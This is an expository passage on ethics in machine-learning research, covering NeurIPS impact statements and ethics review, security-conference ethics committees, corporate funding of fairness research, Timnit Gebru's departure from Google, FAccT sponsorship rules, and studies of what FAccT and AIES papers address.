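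Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), reviewers had to answer two new questions: whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work, and whether the paper raised ethical concerns. Reviewers were to leave ethical concerns out of their score. If the area chair, who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, shared a reviewer's concern, specialists in ethics and machine learning would look at the paper.

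The blog post *The Ethics Board* (Computational Complexity, 2021) quotes the programme chairs' report on the results. The chairs had appointed an ethics adviser and 22 ethics reviewers, who assessed only the thirteen papers that had both strong technical reviews and an ethical flag. The chairs rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as discussing risks more clearly or removing a problematic dataset.

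NeurIPS had more than 9,000 submissions that year, so about one in seven hundred went to the ethics reviewers. More papers probably raised concerns, since technically weak ones never reached the ethics reviewers. The blogger could not tell what criteria the chairs had used for the four rejections, and warned that there was "a fine line" between punishing misconduct and rejecting papers whose questions or results one dislikes.

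### What the authors wrote

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings. They counted anything over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter statements to see whether each paper's authors had opted out. They found 185 opt-outs, about 10 per cent of all papers, though 45 of these were ambiguous. The opt-out rate varied greatly by subject.

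| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Even for theory papers, three-quarters of authors wrote something, although the organisers had told them they did not need to. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and it discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of that paper's authors contributed mainly to this analysis.

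Impact statements in language processing papers averaged 223 words, even excluding the GPT-3 paper, compared with 166 in computer vision papers. This is surprising because the best-known audits of the previous two years had examined programs that analyse faces.

Ashurst and colleagues compared the attention given to benefits and harms by counting synonyms in the statements. Words related to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words related to "negative" 3.6 times. Words related to "strength" were about twice as common as words related to "limitation". They called the method crude, since an author can write that a program will help doctors without using any word for "positive".

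Nanayakkara and colleagues took a random sample of 300 statements and sorted passages into themes, stopping when further statements added little new. Efficiency was the most common theme they counted, appearing in 30 per cent of statements. Bias appeared in 24 per cent, robustness and reliability in 21 per cent, privacy in 19 per cent, the environment in 10 per cent and jobs in 6 per cent. Authors often presented efficiency as good in itself, without explaining whom a faster program would help. Their use of "bias" could also be unclear. One paper on removing noise from images warned that failures might cause "biases" in other systems, but did not specify whether this meant statistical errors or discrimination.

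About 64 per cent of the statements mentioned who might be affected, though often just by naming a field such as health care. Only 24 per cent indicated who should address a problem.

In one of the more thoughtful statements, Mate and colleagues described specific consequences of their method that a health service could prepare for. Their algorithm helps to plan the work of community health workers and can track thousands of cases, far more than a person could. "Just making this capability available could encourage the automation of applicable interventions", they wrote, and health workers might then lose their jobs to automated calls or texts. They also pointed out that a worker's data-entry mistake could lead to a wrong recommendation.

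At the other extreme, one group wrote, "Our work does not have any negative societal impacts", and gave no reason. Many authors did slightly more, describing the benefits of their work and ending with a brief warning, for instance that any method of its kind might have military uses.

### What researchers thought of the exercise

For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault of the Montreal company Element AI surveyed researchers through mailing lists and social media. They received 50 anonymous replies, 37 of them from people who had submitted to the conference. The percentages are only a rough guide because the respondents were self-selected and a tiny share of the thousands of authors.

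Most of the 37 researchers had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 31 had no help with it from anyone but their co-authors. More than three-quarters believed that it had not affected the decision on their paper. Almost 90 per cent did not know how reviewers would judge it, yet 43 per cent were confident that theirs was adequate, which would make sense if they expected nobody to check.

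Respondents as a whole rejected "broader impact" as the right way to frame the requirement, by 56 to 44. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another called the requirement one more burden on overworked researchers. Supporters valued having to think about the effects of their work. When asked what would have helped, 92 per cent wanted examples of good statements.

### Arguments for and against

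Supporters of the rule wanted to make reflection routine. In a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, Jack Poulson, founder of the watchdog Tech Inquiry, saw "a lot of value even in getting people to think about these things". Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) added in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that researchers know the technical limits of their methods best and may foresee a use years before a product exists, which would give lawmakers more time. When everyone has to write a statement, outsiders can also see which risks the field agrees on and which it overlooks.

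Critics replied that computer scientists have no training in predicting social effects. Prunkl and colleagues took this seriously, noting that nobody would ask an ethicist to add a paragraph on whether an algorithm is computationally feasible. They cited a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their projects when they applied for grants. Most applicants wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. Some later said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who did better had brought in specialists from other fields.

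Hecht and colleagues had answered part of this objection in 2018. Researchers already make uncertain predictions whenever they claim that their work will benefit society, so they can hardly cite uncertainty as a reason not to discuss harms. Some harms were also easy to foresee, such as the loss of driving jobs to autonomous vehicles. This is a good reply to authors who want to mention only benefits, but it doesn't show that they can predict harms better than benefits, and an author could consistently leave out both.

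A second objection, supported by the two-hour statements and the ready-made sentence, was that people would comply without thinking. Hecht and colleagues had expected some boilerplate but thought even that was better than papers that almost never mentioned harm. A later study of influential machine learning papers supported their view that harm had rarely been mentioned. Prunkl and colleagues were less sure that a bad statement was better than none, because readers might assume that someone had checked for risks, and researchers might come to see ethics as a box to tick. The main British research funder had dropped the separate impact section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself.

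The most serious objection was that the statements came too late to affect the research they described. A university ethics board examines a study before it begins, and a funder can refuse to pay for it, but NeurIPS authors wrote their statements after finishing the work. In 2020 they had less than four months between the announcement and the June deadline, so few could have chosen a different project. Defenders could reply that someone who has to write a statement every year may choose the next project differently. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it was too early to know, and suggested interviewing researchers and checking whether the concerns in one year's statements influenced the next year's work.

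### From statement to checklist

Michael Littman, who answered questions for the conference, expected norms for the statements to take shape "over the next several conferences", according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020). At the 2020 meeting, a group including Solon Barocas, the co-founder of FAT/ML, and Deborah Raji, who had co-written the second audit of face-analysis programs, held a day-long workshop on the subject. Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues attributed the new rules to a recognition that existing research norms had failed, in the abstract of *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (2020).

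The separate statement lasted one year. After consulting authors and considering the views expressed at the workshop, the 2021 chairs concluded that people wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They replaced the statement with a checklist, which also covered topics such as reproducibility. One question was, "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. The chairs allowed an extra page, which authors could use for this discussion or for other material, such as another experiment.

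Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and "broader impact". They found a discussion in 768 papers, or 33 per cent, whereas authors had made some attempt at one in 90 per cent of the 2020 papers. The search could have missed discussions that used different wording, but a check of a dozen papers without the phrases found none. Even if the search had missed one in five, fewer than half of the papers would have included a discussion. Most authors seem to have written about social effects in 2020 because they were required to.

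Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the 2021 statements. Although the organisers had now asked specifically about harms, 36 per cent described benefits, and some described only benefits. Fourteen per cent attributed possible harm to malicious users. Only 11 per cent proposed a way to reduce harm, and just five papers put one into practice.

Ethics review, by contrast, grew quickly. In 2021 NeurIPS sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, even those it would probably reject, because it wanted to educate authors. Liu and colleagues had access to the reviews of 50 papers and knew of another 215 rejected papers whose reviews were private, for a total of 265, about twenty times as many as in 2020. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process*, by Chen, Mackey and Poland, reports that by 2023 the conference had 396 ethics reviewers and another 76 emergency volunteers. Language-processing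 researchers had set up a similar system. At NAACL (2021), one of their main conferences, reviewers referred 143 of the 1,797 main-track submissions, or 8 per cent, to an ethics committee.

The areas of expertise NeurIPS listed for these reviewers for 2022 included privacy, copyright and plagiarism as well as discrimination and harmful applications. A growing number of referrals therefore does not show that more people worried about fairness.

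NeurIPS also adopted a code of ethics. Its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* quoted Hecht and colleagues' argument that researchers can no longer "simply assume" their work will do more good than harm. But ethics reviews were mainly meant to give authors feedback, and the conference would reject a paper only rarely, for gross violations. The checklist remained in the 2025 paper template. Authors had to answer yes, no or not applicable when asked whether they had discussed positive and negative effects on society.

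### How computer security did it

In computer security, ethics review grew instead out of scandals over how researchers had conducted their studies. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) traced this history in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, using 99 calls for papers from the field's four leading conferences and interviews with ten senior and ten junior researchers.

The discussion began in the 2000s, when researchers wanted to infiltrate botnets, networks of computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge, and some asked whether they should. In 2013 USENIX Security, one of the four conferences, added a sentence about ethics to its call for papers. Two years later, researchers published Encore, a study of internet censorship that had used thousands of people's browsers, without their knowledge, to test whether websites were accessible. This could have endangered people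 in countries with repressive governments. The networking conference that accepted the paper printed a statement of its ethical concerns on the paper's first page.

A worse scandal followed in 2021, over researchers at the University of Minnesota who had deliberately submitted flawed code to Linux, the open-source operating system, to see whether its maintainers would notice. The maintainers had not been asked for consent and were furious. The security conference IEEE S&P had accepted the paper. In 2022 IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees, and a third conference, NDSS, has one too. Several interviewees saw the Linux affair as a cause, though one called it only a catalyst.

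The security committees work much like ethics review at NeurIPS. A reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members question the authors, and the programme chairs decide. But security committees mostly ask what the researchers did, such as whether they obtained consent or warned a manufacturer before publishing a flaw, and they can often find out. A NeurIPS reviewer has no way to establish whether a new optimisation method will end up in a weapon, which is probably one reason the machine learning organisers were reluctant to reject papers over their impact statements.

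USENIX Security was less reluctant, and in 2025 it required an ethics section in every paper. It rejected over 20 per cent of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. A conference chair told Hantke and colleagues that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Two junior researchers admitted copying the section from other papers or having a language model write it.

The interviews also provide some of the better evidence that such rules can work. More than half of the 20 researchers said ethics sections helped them reflect on their work. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security in 2025 than for any other conference, and now used those reflections as a starting point for new papers. People who agree to an interview about ethics are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so their answers may not be typical. Supporters argued that the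 rule had to cover everyone, because the papers with the worst problems tend to come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to them.

Several interviewees recommended a checklist like the one at NeurIPS, which would make the task clearer and reduce rejections over formalities. But security committees also see a study only once it is finished, and some junior researchers wanted to consult them earlier. According to two senior members, authors could once ask for advice on the ethics of a paper, but the service closed because so few people used it.

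## Company funding and Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

When NeurIPS asked its authors in 2020 to consider the social effects of their work, some of the best-known researchers on those effects worked for technology companies, which also helped pay for meetings on the subject. According to the *Wired* article *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), Microsoft and Google were the only corporate sponsors of FAT/ML in 2016. By 2019, DeepMind, Spotify and Twitter had joined them as sponsors of FAT*, alongside six foundations.

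Companies also helped fund some government grants. In March 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds much of American computer science, announced joint grants with Amazon for research on fairness in AI. Each was to contribute up to $10 million over three years. The NSF chose the projects, so Amazon could not direct money to researchers it favored. But Amazon was then disputing Raji and Buolamwini's audit of its face-analysis program, and the grants allowed it to appear as a supporter of fairness research.

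Google hired Margaret Mitchell, an expert in software that describes images, in 2016, just after it published its first paper on fairness, apparently the one on equality of opportunity by Hardt and colleagues. Managers had held the paper back for months while they debated whether Google should discuss discrimination by software in public. Mitchell formed a small Ethical AI team in late 2017. Timnit Gebru, who had co-written "Gender Shades" while at Microsoft, became its co-leader in 2018. The team of about a dozen included sociologists and anthropologists, and it tried to change products as well as publish research. For example, when Gmail suggested replies that assumed an engineer was a "he", a team member raised the problem with an engineer on the project, and Google eventually removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions.

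Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, measured company ties in 10,772 papers from 2015 to 2019 at NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR, a computer vision conference. The share of papers that academics and company staff wrote together rose by 3.6 percentage points a year, while the share by academics alone fell by 2.9 points and the share by company staff alone hardly changed. Between 15 and 20 per cent of the purely academic papers named a company in their acknowledgements, but only three papers in total had an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

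The last two figures do not mean that thousands of authors hid their funding, because someone who thanks Google in the acknowledgements has disclosed a connection. But neither the search nor readers could distinguish a large grant from a donated graphics card or a friend's comments, which is a good argument for a proper disclosure statement.

### "Stochastic Parrots" and Google's demand

A large language model learns statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to interpret or produce language. By 2020 Google was using one, BERT, in its search engine, and that year OpenAI released GPT-3. In September Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 colleagues had met to discuss the technology's future without inviting anyone from their team. Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they decided to write a paper on the risks. Mitchell, three other Google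 researchers and a student of Bender's joined them. They called it "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" because a language model, like a parrot, repeats what it has picked up without knowing what it means.

The paper surveyed earlier work and contained no new experiments. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes the four risks in the draft:

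- **Cost.** An earlier study had estimated that training one model by an especially demanding method would emit as much carbon dioxide as five cars do in their lifetimes. Rich organisations get most of the benefit, while climate change hurts poor communities most.
- **Data.** Text from the web contains abuse and under-represents people with little internet access, and the collections are too large for anybody to check.
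- **Misdirected effort.** Researchers who build ever larger models have less time for systems that might understand language, or that could learn from small, carefully chosen collections.
- **Deception.** People trust fluent text. In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and police arrested him.

The authors submitted the paper to FAccT after getting internal approval. In November Megan Kacholia, an executive in Google's research division, told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names by the 27th, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of objections to read to her but not give her. By Gebru's account, these included the complaint that the paper was too bleak and the claim that Google had already engineered its own models to avoid the problems. Gebru sent back six pages of comments and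 asked how she could revise the paper.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, later explained the decision in an email to staff, which Platformer printed in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru had written to colleagues that she had sent the paper to more than thirty researchers for comment and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she started writing.

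Dean's complaint about timing may be fair, but his complaint about missing references is weak. The draft had 128 references and discussed some of the work on efficiency and bias, which it described as insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had checked his papers for sensitive disclosures but never for the quality of the literature review. Reviewers normally deal with missing references by asking authors to add them, and FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper.

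### Whether Gebru resigned

On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made the process more open in future. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once she had prepared her team. In the other, to an internal list for women and their allies at Google Brain, the company's best-known AI laboratory, she accused Google of silencing marginalised people and urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity "because it doesn't make a difference".

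Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions and that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of the message to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

Google has always said that Gebru resigned. According to Information Age, Gebru wrote on Twitter that she had only asked for conditions and had promised to respond after her holiday. Vice reported that Bengio was unaware of any resignation.

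The two sides mostly agree about what happened. Gebru had offered to leave at a later date if Google refused her conditions. Google refused them, chose the date itself and cut off her email before she returned. Calling this a resignation is a stretch, since she had wanted time to hand over her work. But the emails do not prove that Google dismissed her for criticising language models, because Kacholia also objected to the message about diversity. Simonite could not establish who had decided to block the paper, or why. Some people at Google thought that it came too close to search and advertising, the company's main sources of income. Others suspected that rival teams with closer ties to the products resented Gebru's group for working on language models.

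By 4 December more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a letter of protest. VentureBeat (2020) reported that some outside researchers refused to review Google's papers. Later that month the Ethical AI team wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to Fortune (2020), the team asked him to offer Gebru a more senior post, have Dean and Kacholia apologise, and commit the company publicly to academic integrity. Luke Stark, Fish's co-author on the reflexive design paper, turned down a $60,000 grant from Google.

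### Mitchell's dismissal and FAccT's decision

Mitchell believed that sexism and racism had contributed to Gebru's removal. She wrote a program to collect her notes on discriminatory incidents from her work email. Google suspended her on 20 January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. In a statement to Times Higher Education, Google accused her of breaking its conduct and security rules by copying confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's lawyers said that Google had fired her for raising concerns about race and gender.

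Google put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. It also promised researchers firmer guidance on its priorities. A source at the company said this would mean lawyers and product teams would be more involved in papers on sensitive or commercial subjects. Bengio left for Apple.

"Stochastic Parrots" was due to appear that March at FAccT, a conference that Google was sponsoring and that Gebru and Mitchell were helping to organise. Shortly before the meeting, the executive committee decided that keeping Google as a sponsor "would not be in the best interests of the community", Michael Ekstrand, one of the sponsorship chairs, told VentureBeat. DeepMind, which had the same parent company, remained a sponsor. The paper appeared under the names of Bender, Gebru, Bender's student Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Mitchell.

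### The argument that companies shape research

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, had made a sweeping version of this argument a year earlier in "The Invention of 'Ethical AI'", published in *The Intercept*. A government can let companies follow voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost them little, or restrict or ban a technology. Ochigame argued that companies supported academic work on ethics because it kept the debate on the first two options. This may explain why a company would rather pay for research on error rates than for a campaign against face recognition. It is less convincing as an account of how the field began. Moritz Hardt told Simonite that when he co-founded FAT/ML, "People thought it was silly to work on this."

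"The Grey Hoodie Project", by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, compared technology companies with cigarette makers. Nearly 60 per cent of the researchers it examined at four leading universities had taken money from large technology companies, according to VentureBeat. The tobacco industry had often funded respectable science, such as work on heredity and cancer, which its lawyers then cited as evidence that the link between smoking and lung disease was uncertain. A funder can therefore mislead the public without corrupting any study, by choosing which questions to fund. The 60 per cent figure indicates how many researchers companies might influence in this way, but not how many changed their research questions.

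*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) examined a paper, published by FAccT in 2021, on an audit of hiring software sold by Pymetrics. The software gave job applicants a set of tasks and scored them by their similarity to an employer's successful staff. Christo Wilson led the audit. He had co-chaired the programme committee of the first FAT* and was on the conference's executive committee when the paper was published. Pymetrics paid Wilson's university, supplied the source code and set the criteria. The auditors mainly tested whether the software met the 80 per cent rule, and found that it did. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive.

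The paper disclosed all these ties to the company. Young and colleagues replied that it would probably not have been submitted if the software had failed, and that the audit did not assess whether the 80 per cent rule was an adequate test of fairness. Pymetrics advertised its product as independently audited. Young and colleagues blamed this partly on FAccT's acceptance of the paper, although they dated the company's post to May 2020, ten months before the conference.

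In 2021 FAccT did not require full funding disclosures during review, but it introduced more detailed disclosures in 2022. Young and colleagues wanted the ACM to go further and run a public registry of research funding. The registry would track funding to laboratories and departments over many years, because a doctoral student may not know who ultimately pays for a project. Young and colleagues also wanted more activists at FAccT and open debates about conflicts of interest.

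Hagendorff and Meding cite experiments in which readers sometimes trusted experts more after the experts disclosed a conflict of interest, while the experts felt freer to exaggerate. A registry might avoid some of these problems, since its main users would be people studying patterns of funding.

### What companies offer

Wilson's team could not have read Pymetrics's source code without the company's agreement. The Ethical AI team could change Gmail because its members knew whom to talk to. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face-recognition service to identifying public figures for media customers. Few universities have the data or computing power to study systems on this scale.

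Companies also offered jobs, which were scarcer and paid much less elsewhere, especially for people without a doctorate in computer science. Gebru believed that without this difference, many of her team would not have been at Google, and perhaps not in the technology industry at all.

Company staff also wrote some of the field's most critical papers. Gebru gave Microsoft little warning that "Gender Shades" would expose flaws in its product, yet the company's research laboratory promoted the press coverage on its home page. "Stochastic Parrots" also began inside a company, and its history shows that staff who wrote such papers could not count on being allowed to publish them.

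During the 2020 conference in Barcelona, Google's AI ethics team rented a flower shop for a fair where groups such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition ran tables and workshops. Young and colleagues called the fair the most successful example of activists taking part in FAccT, but complained that it made Google look radical.

### Evidence of influence

Joint papers and lists of sponsors show that companies are present. Establishing their influence requires knowing what researchers would have done without them, and the closest anyone has come is to compare drafts with published papers. *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Business Recorder, describes a review process that Google introduced that year for "sensitive topics", including bias in its own services.

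In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. In one draft, the authors warned that recommendation systems, such as the one that selects YouTube videos, could promote disinformation and unfair results. In the published version, they wrote instead that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and they removed every reference to Google's products.

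That is direct evidence of influence, but it concerns three papers, while Google's staff published more than 200 on responsible AI in a year, according to Dean. There may be other cases, since reporters can find only those that somebody leaks. They will also miss any project that a researcher never proposed for fear of the review. The evidence also doesn't show whether a grant from Google changes what a university professor writes.

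Medical researchers have studied the effect of company funding by comparing large numbers of drug trials. Trials paid for by manufacturers were more likely to favour the sponsor's product, even when the methods were sound. Fairness researchers could make a similar comparison by having two teams audit the same software, only one of them paid by the company. If auditors also had to register each audit before they knew the result, outsiders could count the audits whose results companies withheld. To find out whether company grants change what researchers study, one could compare recipients with unsuccessful applicants before and after the grants were awarded. The registry that Young and colleagues proposed would provide some of the data.

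Existing counts of papers are too crude to show how company funding affects research. Hagendorff and Meding searched for words such as "fairness", "privacy" and "security" and found that the shares of academic and company papers using them differed by only three percentage points. This is evidence that company researchers do not ignore social questions, but a paper calling for a ban and one proposing a cheap adjustment may both use the word "fairness". Hagendorff and Meding also found that companies took up two fashionable technical topics about two years before academics did. The companies may have set the agenda, or hired the people best at spotting promising subjects.

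### FAccT's rules since 2022

In 2022 FAccT's steering committee voted on possible sponsors, rejecting Google and Meta but accepting money from DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) acknowledged that such votes might punish only companies that had recently been in the news. Solon Barocas, who had co-founded FAT/ML, worked for Microsoft, and the review disclosed his conflict of interest. Such conflicts were common, since 18 of the 72 committee members had ties to companies that often sponsored the conference, seven of them to Microsoft.

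The conference raised $365,000 from sponsors that year, 71 per cent of it from companies. This paid for nearly half its expenses, which included $190,000 for travel and accessibility grants. Registration fees brought in only $187,000. The items that Barocas and Hildebrandt considered essential, such as the venue and the online platform, add up to $336,500, so without sponsors the conference would have needed about $150,000 more just to take place. (They put the gap at nearly $200,000, but their total is $50,000 too high.)

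They also questioned whether foundation money is much cleaner. Many foundations get their money from fortunes made in industry and invest in the same companies, and a conference that applies to them competes with campaign groups that have no other source of funding. They saw company sponsorship as a rough tax on the firms that cause many of the problems. Their 22 recommendations included limiting any sponsor to 20 per cent of the total, publishing how much each sponsor gave, gradually reducing industry's share to less than half, and stopping committee members from voting on their own employers or direct competitors.

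FAccT adopted some of this advice. Its *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support*, in force in 2026, gives sponsors no say over papers, speakers or how the conference spends their money. Two objections from the steering committee are enough to force a vote on a sponsor. FAccT also states that accepting money does not mean endorsing the sponsor. The statement sets no limit on the share of funding that comes from one company or from industry. Barocas and Hildebrandt had advised publishing the budget, but organisers present it at the conference's town hall meeting and later share it in an online chat group.

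Meta was supporting the conference again by 2025. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) lists nine supporters for that year, seven of them companies: Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and TikTok. EAAMO, which is much smaller, has relied more on universities, foundations and public bodies. Its sponsorship rules reserve the right to return money.

### Ethics teams and public money

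Gebru founded the independent Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021 with money from foundations. Several companies later cut the AI ethics teams they had built. Twitter dismissed most of its machine learning ethics group in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in early 2023 but kept other staff working on responsible AI. In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to work on generative AI.

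Public funding also became less secure. In April 2025 the NSF announced that it was ending grants that did not fit its new priorities, including some on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. Fairness research is vulnerable to such a policy because much of it compares people by race and sex. The policy posed little direct risk to FAccT itself, which had no government agencies among its sponsors in 2022. Individual researchers face a greater risk. For example, an NSF grant was supporting Meg Young when she co-wrote the criticism of company influence at FAccT, and she had recently been an intern at Microsoft.

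## What the papers at FAccT and AIES were about

Critics of company funding feared that it would narrow the questions researchers asked, and critics of fairness metrics complained that most papers only compared how programs treat different groups. Two teams read the proceedings of 2018 to 2021 to find out what the papers were about, and both published their results at FAccT in 2022, so they were assessing their own field.

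### Four years of FAccT papers

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) covered 224 papers, 186 of them full-length and the rest extended abstracts. Benjamin Laufer and Hoda Heidari read the texts and gave each paper every label that applied. Their co-authors included Jon Kleinberg, who had helped prove the theorem about risk scores, and A. Feder Cooper, who had criticised proofs with unstated moral assumptions.

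By their count, 69 per cent of the papers concerned fairness, 26 per cent accountability and 26 per cent transparency. Long-term effects such as feedback loops were the subject of 17 per cent. In one such loop, police patrol the districts where a program predicts crime, record more crime there and so confirm the prediction. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many papers had several labels.

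Most of the fairness papers studied differences in outcomes between social groups, as both sides had in the COMPAS dispute. Few dealt with fair procedure, such as a defendant's chance to correct a mistake in the file. The accountability papers mostly proposed auditing tools or professional standards, which let an industry govern itself, and contained little about regulation or how to enforce it. The critics of 2018 and 2019 had therefore described the typical fairness paper reasonably well.

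Seventy-five papers used ready-made datasets. Of these, 14 used Adult, a set of American census records, 13 used the COMPAS data, despite their known flaws, and 8 used German Credit, which describes 1,000 people. COMPAS was a standard test for new methods, but only about 6 per cent of the FAccT papers that Laufer and Heidari read used it. Only 23 papers used data that their authors had gathered.

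Since the labels depended on two readers' judgement, the team also used a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together. Fairness and machine learning again dominated, and four of the model's 22 topics were about fairness. A simpler program, which counted morally loaded words, was less reliable. It put 19 per cent of these words under "loyalty", largely because its dictionary lists "group" and "community" there, although "group" in a fairness paper usually means a demographic category.

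### What members thought of the conference

Laufer and colleagues also emailed a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 (6.5 per cent) replied. Respondents gave FAccT an average of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing its members to ideas from other disciplines. They were less sure that the mix of disciplines had helped peer review, giving an average of 3.11 on a scale from 1 ("severely impeded") to 5 ("significantly improved"). The margin of error is about 0.45 either way, so this average is indistinguishable from no effect.

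Of the 54 people who described their politics, 67 per cent chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The rest wrote in their own answers, most often "socialist". In a random sample, this result would make it unlikely that more than 5 or 6 per cent of the members were conservative or libertarian, but these people chose to reply, and conservatives may have been less willing to. The five researchers also placed themselves on the left, and acknowledged that they began the study believing FAccT needed more varied politics and topics.

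In their written answers, respondents disagreed about what the conference was for. Some thought too many papers covered how to improve a technology but not whether anyone should use it. One respondent had heard people speak of engineers "with true disdain", and another worried that members were becoming "a community of people that complains about stuff". Respondents rated the development of algorithms highly for intellectual merit but clearly lower for its benefit to society and as a priority for future work. A few comments from 60 volunteers cannot show how common these views were, though they fit what Gangadharan and Gürses had seen at CRAFT, where hardly any computer scientists proposed a session.

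### How papers treated the people harmed

Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, wanted to know how seriously researchers took the harm that algorithms do to marginalised people. They read the abstract, introduction and closing sections of 526 papers from FAccT and AIES and graded each paper.

"The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics" first classed each paper as concrete or abstract. A concrete paper deals with a technology in use or with identifiable people, such as Chouldechova's study of a child-protection hotline. An abstract paper treats fairness or harm as a formula, a universal principle or a thought experiment.

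They then graded how each paper dealt with unequal effects. The table illustrates the grades with invented papers about software that screens job applicants.

| Grade | Treatment of unequal effects | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The main subject | A test of whether the software rejects deaf applicants more often |
| Medium | Substantial, but not the main subject | A faster way to train the software, with a check for differences between men and women |
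| Weak | A passing mention | A new way to rank CVs, with one sentence warning that such programs can discriminate |
| Agnostic | No mention | A new way to rank CVs, judged only by its accuracy |
| Inadequate | Naive, or likely to make inequality worse | A program that rejects people from high-crime districts, with no thought about who lives there |

For papers graded strong, medium or weak, the team also recorded whether the authors named the people at risk, such as black women, or wrote only about harm in general. The authors named the people at risk in 89 per cent of the strong papers, 76 per cent of the medium ones and 37 per cent of the weak ones.

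Over the four years, 40 per cent of the papers were agnostic, 31 per cent weak and 17 per cent medium, and the remaining 12 per cent were either strong or inadequate. Between 2018 and 2021, the share of agnostic papers fell from 61 to 29 per cent, while the combined share of medium and strong papers rose from 12 to 37 per cent. The share of concrete papers rose from 41 to 59 per cent.

The agnostic share may be somewhat too high in every year, because the team would have missed any discussion of harm that appeared only in the middle of a paper. Some papers did not fit the grades, such as one that examined which behaviour China's social credit system rewards and punishes. That question is of public concern but has little to do with differences between groups.

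Birhane and colleagues looked more closely at papers that cited ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. Many used the case to introduce a fairer way of predicting who would reoffend, without asking why the police arrest some people more than others or whether better predictions would help the people being assessed. One exception, by Krafft, Young and others, presented an algorithm-auditing toolkit they had designed with community organisers and people who had experienced marginalisation.

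### Papers graded "inadequate"

The first four grades measure how much attention a paper gives to unequal effects, while "Inadequate" concerns whether its approach is acceptable. The team added this grade late in designing the scheme and defined it as "naive, ill-considered, ill-advised, or anti-equity". Two of the papers that received it show how much the grade could depend on the reader.

Kit Rodolfa, Rayid Ghani and others had worked with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office on a program that predicted who was likely to be arrested again, so that the office could prepare social services for them. Birhane and colleagues credited them with "a healthy discussion on equity" but thought they had said too little about racism in the justice system and about how the program would look to someone it selected. Yet Ben Green had recommended a similar approach, in which the response to a prediction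 does less harm to people with high scores. A reader who agreed with Green might have graded the paper medium or strong. The lower grade can be defended on the grounds that help from a prosecutor's office is not the same as help from a clinic, and that officials could later use a list of likely offenders for something else.

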